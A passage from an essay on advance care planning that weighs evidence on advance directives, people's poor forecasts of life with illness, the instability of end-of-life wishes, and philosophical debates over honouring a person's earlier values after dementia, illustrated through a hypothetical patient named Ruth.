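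Morrison and colleagues also think advance care planning does some harm. It takes effort that hospitals could put into other care, and a directive can discourage people from talking about the current decision. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some overwhelmed hospitals followed written documents instead of consulting the patient or proxy. Morrison and colleagues would still have people appoint a proxy, but they would put the rest of the effort into training clinicians and preparing families for discussions when a real decision arises.

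Rebecca Sudore, whose three-step method of preparing proxies dates from 2010, published a reply to the article with Susan Hickman and Anne Walling. The two sides later met on GeriPal, a podcast about geriatrics and palliative care, where they agreed to disagree but also found that they agreed on many issues. The Catholic Health Association's *Plea to rethink advance care planning draws praise and criticism* includes a proposal to reward continuing conversations and lasting relationships between patients and clinicians, which might suit both sides.

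Part of the disagreement is about what planning is for. The large trials are discouraging if the purpose is to match later care to earlier wishes. Sudore and Fried argued that the purpose is to prepare people to make decisions, and by that standard the dialysis trial succeeded, because patients felt less conflicted and bereaved proxies were less anxious. Morrison and colleagues anticipate the defence that planning is necessary but not sufficient for good care, and reply that treating it as essential takes money and attention from things that may matter more.

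The five trials also differ in what they tested. One, with 515 seriously ill patients, compared directives with different default options, so it tested form design more than planning. The nursing-home trial used videos, which may be much less effective than an interview with a trained professional. Trained staff can get patients to take part in planning. In an Australian trial of 309 hospital patients aged 80 or over, reported by NEJM Clinician, 81 percent of those offered help from trained nurses or other health workers took part, compared with 1 percent of the others.

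Averages can also hide a benefit. A record can change care only for a patient who loses capacity, faces a decision, and would otherwise have received the wrong treatment. If that happens to 10 in every 100 patients, and good records correct half of those cases, the overall difference would be five percentage points. A trial could easily miss a difference of that size, though it would matter a great deal to those five patients.

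*Advance care planning (ACP) to promote receipt of value-concordant care*, a response to this debate, found that the results varied with patients' priorities. It notes that most American hospitals have prolonged life by default unless they have written instructions to do otherwise. A request for less treatment can therefore change a patient's care, while a request for all possible treatment mostly matches what would happen anyway. A study that combines the two groups will tend to understate how much records help patients who want less treatment.

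On the evidence so far, Morrison and colleagues have a good case that a general planning campaign shouldn't be expected to improve care, but their case is weaker against a careful record by someone like Ruth. They recommend preparing families and proxies instead, but Ruth has no family or proxy to prepare.

### Is matching the right test?

The sociologist Susan Shapiro thinks researchers have spent too long asking how well proxies predict patients' choices, which she considers the wrong question. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares the standard studies to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television show in which couples guessed each other's answers. Researchers who judge proxies by how often their answers match the patient's must assume that the patient's preferences are knowable, that the proxy has accurate information, and that "time stands still". They must also assume that patients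 get the proxies they want, that those proxies have no interests of their own, and that everyone involved wants substituted judgment.

Patients often don't want their own preferences to settle the decision. Fagerlin and Schneider cite two hospital studies, SUPPORT and HELP, in which 78 and 71 percent of patients, respectively, preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor. Fagerlin told American Medical News that most people don't hold extreme beliefs about treatments and "just want the person they love and trust the most" to decide well. A wife who departs from her husband's answer on a questionnaire may therefore be doing what he asked of her. People's answers also change, sometimes within months.

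Shapiro observed real decisions instead. According to the American Bar Foundation's *ABF Scholar Sheds a Light on Life-and-Death Decisions in Intensive Care* (2019), she and a medical social worker spent more than two years in two intensive care units at a large city hospital, observing about 1,000 discussions between doctors and families. Some relatives followed the patient's instructions or tried to decide as the patient would. Others tried to do what was best for the patient, waited for the patient to recover enough to choose, left the outcome to God, or followed their own wishes. Many changed their approach over time.

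Just under half of the patients without capacity reportedly had directives, and families and staff rarely discussed what was in them. Shapiro compared patients with and without directives on almost three dozen aspects of the process and its results. The only significant difference was that relatives of patients with directives were more likely to be the first to raise the goals of care. Treatment decisions were no different and no faster, and seemed no easier on the family. For every directive that appeared to help, another failed or even worked against the patient's wishes, sometimes because the patient had misunderstood the jargon or changed their mind without updating the form.

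So Shapiro's objection to the matching test doesn't show that directives help, since they also made little difference in the intensive care units she observed. In the test, unlike in observation, the researcher knows the patient's answer, which is why researchers now use it to score AI systems too. But the test can't handle a case like one Shapiro describes.

A 76-year-old man had signed a document refusing a breathing tube and had given his wife power of attorney. He was in hospital for a fairly minor procedure when tests revealed liver cancer. That night he struggled to breathe, and at 3:25 in the morning, alone in his room, he agreed to the tube. A few hours later his wife, children and daughter-in-law all told the doctor that he would not have wanted it. His wife thought he had simply been frightened. In long conversations over the previous three months, he had told his daughter-in-law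 in detail what he wanted. The doctors consulted the chair of the ethics committee and the staff who had been there overnight, then removed life support at 10:30, and he died around midnight.

A researcher scoring this family would have to choose between the answer he signed and the answer he gave at 3:25. An AI proxy with only the documents would face the same choice, and might reasonably prefer the more recent answer. The family had heard him explain himself when he was calm, so they could argue that he had panicked. Shapiro concludes that discussing how to decide helps proxies at least as much as discussing which outcomes the patient wants. Ruth has no daughter-in-law to vouch for her, so her record should cover whether a frightened yes in the middle of the night ought to count.

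## How well do people foresee what they will want when ill?

The man who signed a refusal and then agreed to a breathing tube may have panicked, or he may have misjudged, while breathing comfortably, how he would feel about a tube when he was struggling to breathe. Most records of values contain forecasts like his. When Ruth writes at 70 that she minds being shut in, she is describing what she dislikes now, but her proxy will read it as a prediction that she will still dislike it at 78.

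People often confuse three findings about these predictions. Healthy people expect illness to make them more miserable than it usually does. People's choices about treatment change with their health and mood. Illness can also change a person's standards for a good life.

Any of these can happen without the others. For example, someone may be happier with a disability than they expected and still refuse the treatments they always said they would refuse. Economists use "experience utility" for how good life feels as it goes along and "decision utility" for the value that people's choices imply. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) compares the two as guides to public policy. The best evidence on forecasting is about people's feelings rather than the choices a proxy has to make.

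### A week of moods on dialysis

People whose kidneys have failed can stay alive on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters their blood, usually three times a week for about three hours. In 1978, researchers had people rate life on dialysis from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Healthy people put it at 0.39 and patients at 0.56. Later studies found similar gaps for other conditions, but a gap doesn't show which group is wrong. Patients might exaggerate how good their lives are to avoid sounding like complainers to their carers, or they might remember good hours better than bad ones.

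Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, avoided this problem by sampling moods as they happened. They gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people matched for age, race, sex and education. For a week the device beeped at random times, usually once every 90 minutes, and the person rated how they had felt just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Each person answered about 40 times. At the end of the week, they estimated their moods in several situations.

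| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mood they remembered having that week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mood they would expect on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Mood they would expect if they had never been ill | 1.16 | not asked |

The dialysis patients' moods were slightly lower than healthy people's, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study of this size can't rule out a real difference of about 0.3 points. Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their average mood by about 1.2 points, from pleasant to unpleasant. The patients weren't exaggerating, since their memory of the week matched the ratings they had entered at the time.

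The patients also misjudged how they would feel if their kidneys had never failed. They put their mood at 1.16, well above the actual mood of people without kidney failure. They had adapted more than they realized. So living through one illness doesn't necessarily make a person good at predicting what the next will be like.

Only 35 percent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and volunteers may be the ones who have adapted best. To check this, Riis and colleagues asked patients who had declined to take part to rate their usual mood, and the average was 0.74. That is reassuring, but it comes from a single question rather than a week of repeated ratings. The study also could not include patients who had stopped dialysis and died. The participants' average age was 49, and the researchers excluded people with dementia, so Ruth could not have been in the study.

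Ill and healthy people may differ in ways other than their health, which makes comparisons between them less certain. One remedy is to follow the same people over time. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) describes a study in which people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later, with and without a new kidney. Those who received a kidney overestimated the quality of life they later reported, and those who didn't underestimated it.

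### Happy, but not wanting resuscitation

Locked-in syndrome seems a much harder test. It usually follows a brainstem stroke and leaves a person fully conscious but paralysed and unable to speak. They may communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French association for people with the condition. Respondents rated their lives on a scale from −5, the worst time they had ever had, to +5, their memory of the best time before the stroke.

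Of the 65 people whose answers were complete enough to use, 47 (72 percent) rated their lives at 0 or above, which the researchers counted as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18.

The survey does not establish that most locked-in people are happy. If everyone the researchers could not count was unhappy, the happy share would fall from 72 percent to 28 percent (47 of 168). That assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but people who skipped the well-being questions did have more pain than those who answered. Each person also needed a carer's help to fill in the form. People who had been locked in for longer were happier, which could mean that adaptation takes years or that unhappy patients die sooner.

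*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed 39 people for six years. Nearly three-quarters had a stable or improved quality of life, according to the summary in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, and people who came to need a feeding tube or a breathing tube during those years did no worse than the others. But the six-year results include only people who survived that long.

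The French survey's most useful result for a proxy concerns resuscitation. Only half of the happy respondents wanted doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped, compared with 14 percent of the unhappy ones. Mood clearly made a difference, yet a proxy who assumed that a happy person would want resuscitation would have been wrong about half the time. Bruno and colleagues admit that this makes the happy respondents' answers harder to interpret. Perhaps some enjoyed their lives but thought they had lived long enough, or feared surviving with further brain damage. If Ruth is content at 78, that is evidence of how her life feels to her, but it doesn't settle whether she would want a ventilator.

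Bruno and colleagues also propose a moratorium on requests to die made by people who have recently become locked in, because well-being may take up to a year to settle. A written refusal could take effect in the first week after a stroke, before well-being has had time to settle.

### Why the forecasts go wrong

Psychologists have suggested several mechanisms, one of which is the focusing illusion. A healthy person who imagines dementia focuses on the abilities it takes away, such as remembering names, driving and following the plot of a novel, and forgets that most of an ordinary day would still consist of meals, weather and the radio.

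People also seldom anticipate their capacity to cope with a loss. They lower some ambitions, take up things they can still do, and find explanations that make the loss easier to bear. In one study, assistant professors expected winning or losing tenure to affect their happiness more than former assistant professors reported it had.

Loewenstein and colleagues study projection bias, in which people assume that their future tastes will be closer to their present ones than they turn out to be. In an experiment they cite, office workers chose a snack to eat a week later. Among those who would be eating it straight after lunch, 26 percent picked something unhealthy if they had just had lunch when they chose, compared with 42 percent if they were hungry. The hungry ones knew that they would want less after lunch, since 78 percent of hungry people chose an unhealthy snack for a time when they would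 be hungry again, but they didn't adjust enough. People made this error about hunger, which they had felt thousands of times, whereas someone predicting what they will want with dementia has no experience of it to draw on.

These mechanisms call for different remedies. If the problem is that people focus too narrowly on the illness, reminding them of everything it leaves unchanged should help. Loewenstein and colleagues report that a range of such exercises instead lowered healthy people's estimates of how good patients' lives are. Getting people to think carefully about how they adapt sometimes brought their estimates closer to what patients report. So for disability, at least, narrow attention seems to matter less than failing to foresee one's own adjustment.

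### The formula for projection bias

Loewenstein and colleagues assume that a forecast lies somewhere between how the person will really feel and how they would feel if their tastes never changed. In symbols:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

Here c is what the person will go through, s is the state they will be in at the time, and s′ is the state they are in now. In the dialysis example, the state is how used to dialysis the person is. The function u is how good the experience is for someone in a given state, and ũ is the person's forecast of it. The number α runs from 0, where the person predicts perfectly, to 1, where they assume their tastes won't change.

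Suppose a healthy woman of 60 rates life with moderate dementia on the scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. With her current tastes she rates it 0.2, but once she was used to it she would rate it 0.6 (both numbers are invented). If α is 0.5, her forecast of that later rating is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

| α | Her forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
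| 1 | 0.20 |

If she refuses life-sustaining treatment for any life she expects to rate below 0.45, she will sign a refusal whenever α is above 0.375. She will do this even though she correctly expects to adapt somewhat to dementia and would later rate her life well above 0.45.

α is hard to estimate for illness. If the shares of office workers choosing unhealthy snacks roughly measure how much they wanted them, α is about 0.31 for people who were hungry when they chose and 0.42 for people who were full. These figures may not hold for dementia. The dialysis ratings can't be used to estimate α either, because they show only the gap between forecast and experience, which is α multiplied by how much tastes change. A gap of 0.17 could come from a strong bias and a small change in tastes, or from a weak bias and a large change.

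An AI proxy could easily be programmed to correct for projection bias by adjusting everyone's forecast upwards. But without knowing Ruth's α or her later tastes, it would be replacing her judgement with a guess based on other people's averages.

The formula also treats the later rating as the truth. That seems right for choosing a snack, but Riis and colleagues point out that people may fear illness for its effect on meaning, achievement and identity as well as on mood. If the woman of 60 refuses treatment because she doesn't want to be remembered as someone who couldn't follow a conversation, she isn't predicting her feelings, so evidence about feelings can't show she is wrong.

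### Adaptation has limits

Adaptation is less complete than the dialysis study might suggest. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas published an analysis of two large national surveys, one German and one British, that had interviewed the same people year after year, so he could compare their life satisfaction before and after they became disabled. It fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little over the following years. The surveys had recruited these people before they became disabled, so coping well with disability could not have been their reason for volunteering.

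The two results could both be right. Dialysis leaves most ordinary activities possible, whereas some of the disabilities in the surveys prevented people from working. The surveys also asked people to judge their lives as a whole, and someone can have pleasant afternoons in a life that disappoints them. (The dialysis patients answered a question about their whole lives too, and did about as well as the healthy group, but there were only 49 of them.)

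Loewenstein and colleagues list obstacles to adaptation, including uncertainty about whether the situation is permanent and repeated reminders of how things used to be. Dementia seems to be a mixed case. It keeps getting worse, so the person has no fixed condition to get used to, but it may also take away some of the reminders.

They mention noise as one clear exception to the usual pattern. People expect to get used to it, but some studies find that they become more irritated instead. That could matter when Ruth's proxy considers the residence. Ruth, a retired music teacher who is sensitive to sound, might adapt to a smaller room and unfamiliar meals sooner than to a television constantly on in the lounge. No study cited here tested this in care homes, but her record would be more useful if it mentioned noise.

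### New standards, or a new scale?

When someone rates their life as highly after an illness as before it, they may be judging it differently, a change researchers call response shift. In the simplest kind, the person uses the rating scale differently. A patient who has had many bad days might call an afternoon "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it "slightly pleasant", so the patient's ratings could stay high even though their experience has become worse.

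Riis and colleagues can't rule out that vague scales hid the patients' misery, but they think it unlikely. If that were happening, more precise scales should narrow the gap between patients' ratings and healthy people's forecasts. In related work by some of the same researchers, more precise scales widened it. The French survey dealt with the problem by tying each end of the scale to the person's own memories. But paraplegic people may remember the past as happier than it was, which would make the present look worse by comparison.

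The other kind of response shift is a change in what matters to the person. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy respondents may be those who reordered their needs and values, while the unhappy ones could not let go of the values of their earlier lives. Their survey can't confirm this because they questioned people only once, years after the strokes.

A change in how a person uses a scale is only a measurement problem, but if Ruth's priorities change, some of what she wrote at 70 will no longer describe her. She may stop caring about planting things and start caring a great deal about who sits next to her at lunch. Her forecast at 70 of how she would feel without a garden to work in could be accurate for the priorities she had then and still mislead a proxy eight years later. Whether the new priorities should replace the old ones is a separate, ethical question.

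### Wishes dip after a hospital stay

The 401 older outpatients in the 2001 trial of directives also gave three yearly interviews about which of four life-sustaining treatments they would want in each of four serious illnesses. During that time, 88 of them spent more than 48 hours in hospital, and the researchers interviewed these 88 again about two weeks after they went home.

At that extra interview, people wanted less life-sustaining treatment than they had before going into hospital. Several months later, their wishes were almost back to what they had been before. The drop was larger for CPR and tube feeding than for less invasive treatments.

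These people wanted less treatment after a spell of illness, but they should have wanted more if they had simply found illness more bearable than they expected. They may have been tired and low, or they may have seen first-hand what the treatments involve. If they were tired and low, Ruth shouldn't fill in any forms in the fortnight after a hospital stay, but if they had learned what treatment involves, that fortnight is when she knows most. Since the dip fades, she could answer once during that fortnight and once at another time, and let her proxy see both sets of answers. The decision about a ventilator will arise when she is acutely ill, so her answer from just after a hospital stay may be closer to how she would feel then.

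Sudore and Fried cite research in which people who had expected to refuse aggressive treatment if disabled became more willing, once disabled, to accept even invasive treatment with limited benefits, though some went from wanting to live longer to wanting comfort. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a 2020 review, found that most older people with several illnesses would accept CPR, ventilation or continued dialysis in their present state, and that fewer would if they were terminally ill or dependent on others. This looks like the same pattern, but it doesn't prove a forecasting error, because the imagined states were worse than the real ones and the patients might have refused treatment in those states as well.

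### People forget that they have changed their minds

Ruth can correct her record only if she notices that she has changed her mind, and she may not. When psychologists asked older adults about life-sustaining treatment twice, a year apart, those whose choices had changed usually believed they had made the same choice the first time.

A bad mood makes this worse. In another experiment, psychologists put people into a good or a bad mood and asked them to accept or refuse treatments in imaginary situations, such as tube feeding in a coma. Four weeks later, they put them into the same mood or the opposite one and asked them to choose again and to recall their first choices. People in a bad mood the second time changed more of their choices and misremembered more of their first ones than people in a good mood.

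The question "Is this still what you want?" is a poor test if the person can't see what they wrote. They may sincerely say that nothing has changed, even though their directive contradicts what they now want. If they see the old answer first, they may agree with it to seem consistent. An interviewer could ask what they want now, then show them the earlier answer and discuss any difference. Relatives who report that "she always said" something can presumably make the same kind of error.

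### How stable are wishes overall?

Two reviews appear to disagree. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 59 studies that asked patients about their wishes more than once. Of these, 24 gave enough detail to calculate how many wishes stayed the same, and in 17 of the 24, more than 70 percent did. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests.

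*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients and concluded that wishes change frequently. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Murali and colleagues think earlier reviews found stability because they relied on studies that interviewed patients only twice, a short time apart. Among the better studies, the share of patients who had changed their goals or preferences was seven percentage points higher for each additional interview.

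Part of the disagreement comes from how the 2025 review measures instability. It counts a patient as unstable if any answer changed even once, and it uses the highest figure when a study reported several. By that measure, asking more often produces more instability even among people who never change their minds. Suppose everyone has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but gives the wrong answer one time in ten, because they are tired or misread it. With two interviews, 18 percent will appear to have changed at least once. With seven, the most in any of these studies, 52 percent will, which is also a rise of about seven points per additional interview.

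Murali and colleagues found that several of the changes followed the patient's circumstances, which suggests they were not only noise. Patients who felt hopeless moved towards preferring quality of life over length, those who had recently been in hospital moved towards wanting to die at home, and those who misunderstood their prognosis moved towards aggressive treatment. Still, half of patients can change their wishes even if most answers are right most of the time. The consistency of a person's own answers also limits how accurate a model that predicts their choices can appear.

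Murali and colleagues found no difference in how often broad goals and specific preferences changed, although defenders of values histories might hope that values last longer than instructions. But evidence on goals is fairly scarce. *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time*, another recent review, found only four studies of general goals, and most of the research it covered involved white people in North America or Europe.

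*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports on a small group of frail older people who rated the importance of six things up to three times over 24 weeks. For five of the six, including comfort, independence and staying out of hospital, at least 80 percent of people gave stable ratings. For the sixth, extending life, only 61 percent (33 of 54) did.

The five stable items were also the ones that most people rated as important every time. A value that nearly everyone holds has little room to change, and a proxy learns little about the individual from it. Participants were divided on extending life, which between 32 and 43 percent called important at each interview. That value would also matter most in deciding whether Ruth goes on a ventilator, so her proxy probably most needs the part of her record that is most likely to be out of date.

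### Dementia from the inside and the outside

None of the single-illness studies in the 2025 review was about dementia. The closest research to the dialysis comparison asks people with dementia and their carers to rate the patient's quality of life separately. A common tool is the QoL-AD, a scale for people with Alzheimer's disease. It has 13 items, such as energy, mood, memory, friends and the ability to do things for fun, each scored from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), for a total of 13 to 52.

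Patients usually rate their lives a few points higher than their relatives do. Patients tend to give lower scores when they are depressed, while carers tend to give lower scores when the patient needs more help or behaves in difficult ways, or when they are exhausted or depressed themselves. Many patients' scores hold fairly steady even as their memory gets worse.

One explanation is that patients have adapted in ways that carers, like the healthy people who imagined dialysis, can't see. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) report findings that fit this in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, where patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives assume. But locked-in patients can think clearly, while people with dementia may not know how much they have lost. Someone who has forgotten that they no longer see their friends will not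 rate their quality of life lower because of it.

Which rating to use depends on the question. If a proxy wants to know whether Ruth is having a good time, her own answer is better evidence than anyone else's, even if she has forgotten why she might be unhappy. If the question is whether she is safe at home, or in pain that she can't describe, a carer may know better. Carers' ratings also resemble a healthy person's forecast. If a care manager's opinion when Ruth is 78 agrees with the record she made at 70, a proxy shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence, because both may be views of dementia from the outside.

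Many people with advanced dementia can't complete a questionnaire, so observers have to judge their wellbeing from their faces, voices and sleep, and from whether they reach for things or push them away. Nobody can run the dialysis experiment on this group, so claims that healthy people are too gloomy about advanced dementia rely on analogy with milder dementia and other illnesses.

### Does a video inform people or steer them?

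Most people have only a vague idea of advanced dementia, and one obvious remedy is to show it to them. In 2009 the physician Angelo Volandes and colleagues published a randomised trial with 200 people aged 65 or over at clinics in the Boston area. Everyone heard a description of advanced dementia, and 94 of them then watched a two-minute video of a woman who had it. She sat in a wheelchair, had to be fed, and did not respond when people talked to her. Participants then chose the kind of care they would want in that condition.

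| | Description only | Description and video |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 64% | 86% |
| Limited care | 19% | 9% |
| Life-prolonging care | 14% | 4% |
| Unsure | 3% | 1% |
| Changed their choice six weeks later | 29% | 6% |

People who saw the video also knew more about advanced dementia afterwards. Their better knowledge and steadier answers suggest that the video had informed them. Many people have no concrete idea of what "advanced dementia" means, and a choice based only on the phrase may well change in six weeks.

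However, stable answers are not necessarily accurate, because a frightening image would also produce firm answers that people stick to. The two-minute video showed what dementia takes away, from a visitor's point of view. It could not show whether the woman enjoyed her lunch or what she was like when a familiar person held her hand. If healthy people already underestimate adaptation, a film like this probably leaves them better informed about the symptoms but worse at predicting the experience.

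A fairer test would compare it with a second video of equal length that shows the same woman on a good day, perhaps listening to music. If the share choosing comfort care differed a lot between the two videos, the choice of footage would explain much of the effect. The share choosing comfort care was 22 percentage points higher after people watched two minutes of footage that somebody else had selected. Their choices after the video may still be better informed, but an interviewer who uses such a video should record people's choices before and after it, and note which video it was.

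There is better evidence for using exercises about adaptation to correct people's forecasts of their feelings. Sudore and Fried recommend that doctors help patients reflect on whether they have been adapting to their illness. Research suggests that this improves patients' predictions. If a patient once said that being unable to leave the house alone would be unacceptable, and now can't do so, a doctor might remind them of this and ask whether they still think so. These exercises aren't neutral either, because they push people towards accepting life with disability.

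An interviewer could do the same with Ruth's account of leaving her flat, but she doesn't have to rely on imagination to decide where to live. She could spend two weeks at the residence while she still has capacity. Enjoying the stay would be good evidence that she could live there, but hating it would be weaker evidence that she couldn't, because two weeks is too short to adapt and her mood might have recovered by the spring. She should write down what it is like while she is there, including whether the television bothers her, because she may remember it differently a year later.

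## When the person has changed, which values should the proxy follow?

Ruth can improve her forecasts by trying out the residence, but some of her wishes may still clash with how she feels eight years later. Suppose she also wrote at 70, "Once I no longer recognise my friends, don't give me treatment to keep me alive." At 78 she recognises nobody, but she waters her beans twice a day and hums as she waters. Then she gets pneumonia, and a few days on a ventilator would probably let her recover and go home. Her proxy has read her instruction to refuse such treatment, but can also see that she is happy.

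Philosophers usually discuss this problem through Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. Carter (2022) recounts in *Advance Directives* that Margo painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in seemingly random order. The medical student who met her thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia, and argued that her doctors should obey it.

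### Dworkin's two arguments

The argument in Dworkin (1986), *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, concerns autonomy:

1. Competent adults have a right to make decisions about their own lives, including decisions that are bad for them.
2. That right can't depend on people knowing their own interests best, because it also protects people who admit they are acting against their interests, such as smokers who wish they didn't smoke.
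3. Its purpose is to let people shape their lives around their own character and convictions. Dworkin calls this the integrity view.
4. Someone with serious dementia has lost the general capacity to do this, so the right does not cover their present choices.
5. A competent person who decides how others should treat them if they get dementia is deciding what kind of life to have led, so the right covers that decision.
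6. Only a change of mind made while the person could still run their own life cancels it.

If all six are true, a proxy who respects Ruth's autonomy must refuse the ventilator even if she begs for it. Dworkin admits that this is "austere" and that people may find it inhumane to deny such a plea. But anyone who gives in to it is overriding her autonomy for some other reason.

Dworkin defends the sixth premise with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood in writing. An accident leaves him deranged and in need of a transfusion, which he demands. If he will recover his senses and be appalled, giving him blood seems to violate his autonomy. Yet if he had asked for it with a clear head, doctors should have agreed, even if they expected him to regret it the next day. Dworkin infers that honoring the request depends on whether the man was capable of changing his mind when he made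 it. The example may be persuasive partly because the man, unlike Ruth, will recover and object.

Dworkin's later book *Life's Dominion* (1993) adds an argument about welfare, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Experiential interests are interests in how life feels, such as enjoying lunch. Critical interests are interests in what a person values becoming real, whether or not they ever experience it, such as a parent's interest in a child's success. The argument runs:

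1. Critical interests matter more than experiential ones.
2. They can survive the loss of the ability to think about them. It makes sense to look after a dead sailor's beloved boat for his sake.
3. Someone with severe dementia can't form a new view of what makes their life as a whole go well, so their last view stands.
4. If Ruth thought that years of dementia would spoil her life, letting her die is therefore better for her, even though she is enjoying herself.

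The first premise is too strong if it means that critical interests always take priority. Franklin-Hall (2024) objects in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that the smallest gain in someone's critical interests would not be worth intense and prolonged pain.

Both arguments apply to fewer people than they might seem to. For Dworkin, people lose authority over their lives only through a much more general loss of capacity than being unable to decide about a ventilator. At 74, with mild dementia and fairly consistent wishes, Ruth would still have that authority. The argument about autonomy also requires that the person actually made a past decision with their present situation in mind. Neither Ruth's page about her garden, however much it reveals about her, nor a model's guess at what she would have decided meets that requirement. Dworkin would use such evidence only to work out her best interests.

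### Dresser's objections

The law professor Rebecca Dresser thinks a proxy should act for the patient as they are now, because a decision made today can affect only the present and the future and comes too late to serve interests the patient used to have. Dworkin answers with the example of the sailor's boat. That example works partly because looking after the boat does the sailor no harm, whereas Ruth would die if her proxy served her old interests.

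Dresser also argues that people's interests depend on what they can still care about, so dignity and privacy can't affect the welfare of someone too impaired to notice them. Franklin-Hall tests this with an invented care-home resident, Mr. Amato, who wanders the corridors half-dressed. He used to consider privacy essential to a dignified life, but now he doesn't mind. Dresser's view implies that the staff have no reason to dress him for his own sake, which is hard to accept. The case is a fairer test of that view than one involving a ventilator, because being dressed is almost no burden to him.

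Dresser also raises the objection that Blustein set out to answer, that the woman of 78 may no longer be Ruth. Dworkin concedes that many of his conclusions would fail if that were true, but some philosophers would uphold the directive even then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock give the earlier person "something like a property right" over a successor who is no longer a person, much as people have a say over their own corpse. In *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, Persad (2020) bases a similar right on the earlier person's connection to the body. The later woman's consciousness is a problem for both views, as it is for Jecker's comparison with human remains.

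In Jeff McMahan's version of the objection, Ruth remains the same individual, but the weaker the psychological ties between her earlier and later selves, the less reason each has to care about the other. McMahan nonetheless sides with the earlier self when the two conflict and the later one is no longer a person, partly because he doubts that someone with severe dementia has a strong interest in living. That doubt applies poorly to Ruth, who waters beans and hums.

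Dresser's more recent position, in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), doesn't depend on a theory of identity. It rests on the claims that people are bad at foreseeing life with dementia, that many adapt to it, and that society has duties to protect vulnerable people. Dresser would therefore limit the power of directives and have proxies and doctors consider how each option would affect the patient, rejecting those that would cause pain or distress. This would protect Ruth from a needless death at 78, but it would leave her at 70 with no way to refuse in advance a life she objects to for reasons other than how it feels.

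### People with dementia can still value things

Agnieszka Jaworska, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, accepts most of Dworkin's reasoning but rejects a crucial premise in each argument: that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy.

Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them, and Alzheimer's disease often damages the ability to act on values before the ability to hold them. *The problem of value change* (Sergeant, 2024) repeats one of Jaworska's examples, a patient who couldn't name the day of the week or find her way to the bathroom but wanted to volunteer for research so that she could help her "fellow man". She needed someone to arrange it, and Jaworska thinks that is a proxy's job. In Jaworska's view, as long as the patient can value things, her present values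 should guide the proxy, even when they conflict with earlier ones.

According to Carter, Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it in three ways. People think their values are correct, they feel better or worse about themselves depending on whether they live up to them, and they want what they value to happen whether or not they will experience it. Suppose Ruth at 78 gets upset on a wet day because nobody has checked the beans. If she only likes holding the watering can, another pastime might suit her as well. If she says it isn't fair to let the beans die, is ashamed when a plant dies, and wants somebody to look after them while she is in hospital, she seems to value keeping them alive.

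In later work Jaworska requires only that the person can care about something in a lasting way, a test that many more people with dementia would meet. Franklin-Hall points out that this leads to an odd result. Suppose Ms. Bell always wanted her heirlooms to stay in the family, but at 85 she happily gives them to the neighbours. She still cares about other things, so on Jaworska's view her old wish no longer counts. If at 88 she can't care about anything, it counts again. It would be strange for a proxy to ignore the wish for three years and then try to get the heirlooms back.

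Valuing the beans gives Ruth a reason to go on living, which is important. But it isn't an opinion about ventilators, and she may no longer understand the choice she made at 70 well enough to disagree with it.

### Did she change her mind?

Karin Jongsma thinks the values that happen to survive dementia shouldn't outrank those the person held before, because people with dementia don't choose what they forget. Sergeant replies that nobody chooses most of their values, which come from parents, schools and the people they happen to meet, and that others respect those values anyway. Sergeant thinks it matters instead whether the person affirms the values now.

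Sergeant supports this with the example of Carl, who refuses life-extending care if he ever stops recognising his family, because he watched that happen to his grandmother. A car crash then erases his memory of her illness. When his doctor reminds him of the refusal, he no longer wants it. Carl didn't choose to forget, yet his doctor should clearly follow his new wish. But Carl can understand his old reason and reject it, and someone with advanced dementia can't. Sergeant replies that people who can still value things may have changed their preferences even if they can't explain the change.

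Franklin-Hall asks, for each value separately, whether the person can answer for the change. If she can still understand what she used to value and why, her present view replaces the old one, even if she merely drifted away from it. If she can't, she hasn't revised the old value, and it still bears on what is good for her. It doesn't automatically take priority, because things she has come to care about since then count too. A retired scholar with dementia may need someone to finish his book and also more afternoons with his family, and a good proxy would arrange both.

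This seems the most useful of these positions for everyday decisions, where a proxy can often satisfy old and new values together. Franklin-Hall doesn't claim that it settles questions of life and death, and it doesn't, because a proxy can't compromise between old and new values when deciding whether to put Ruth on a ventilator.

### Sour grapes

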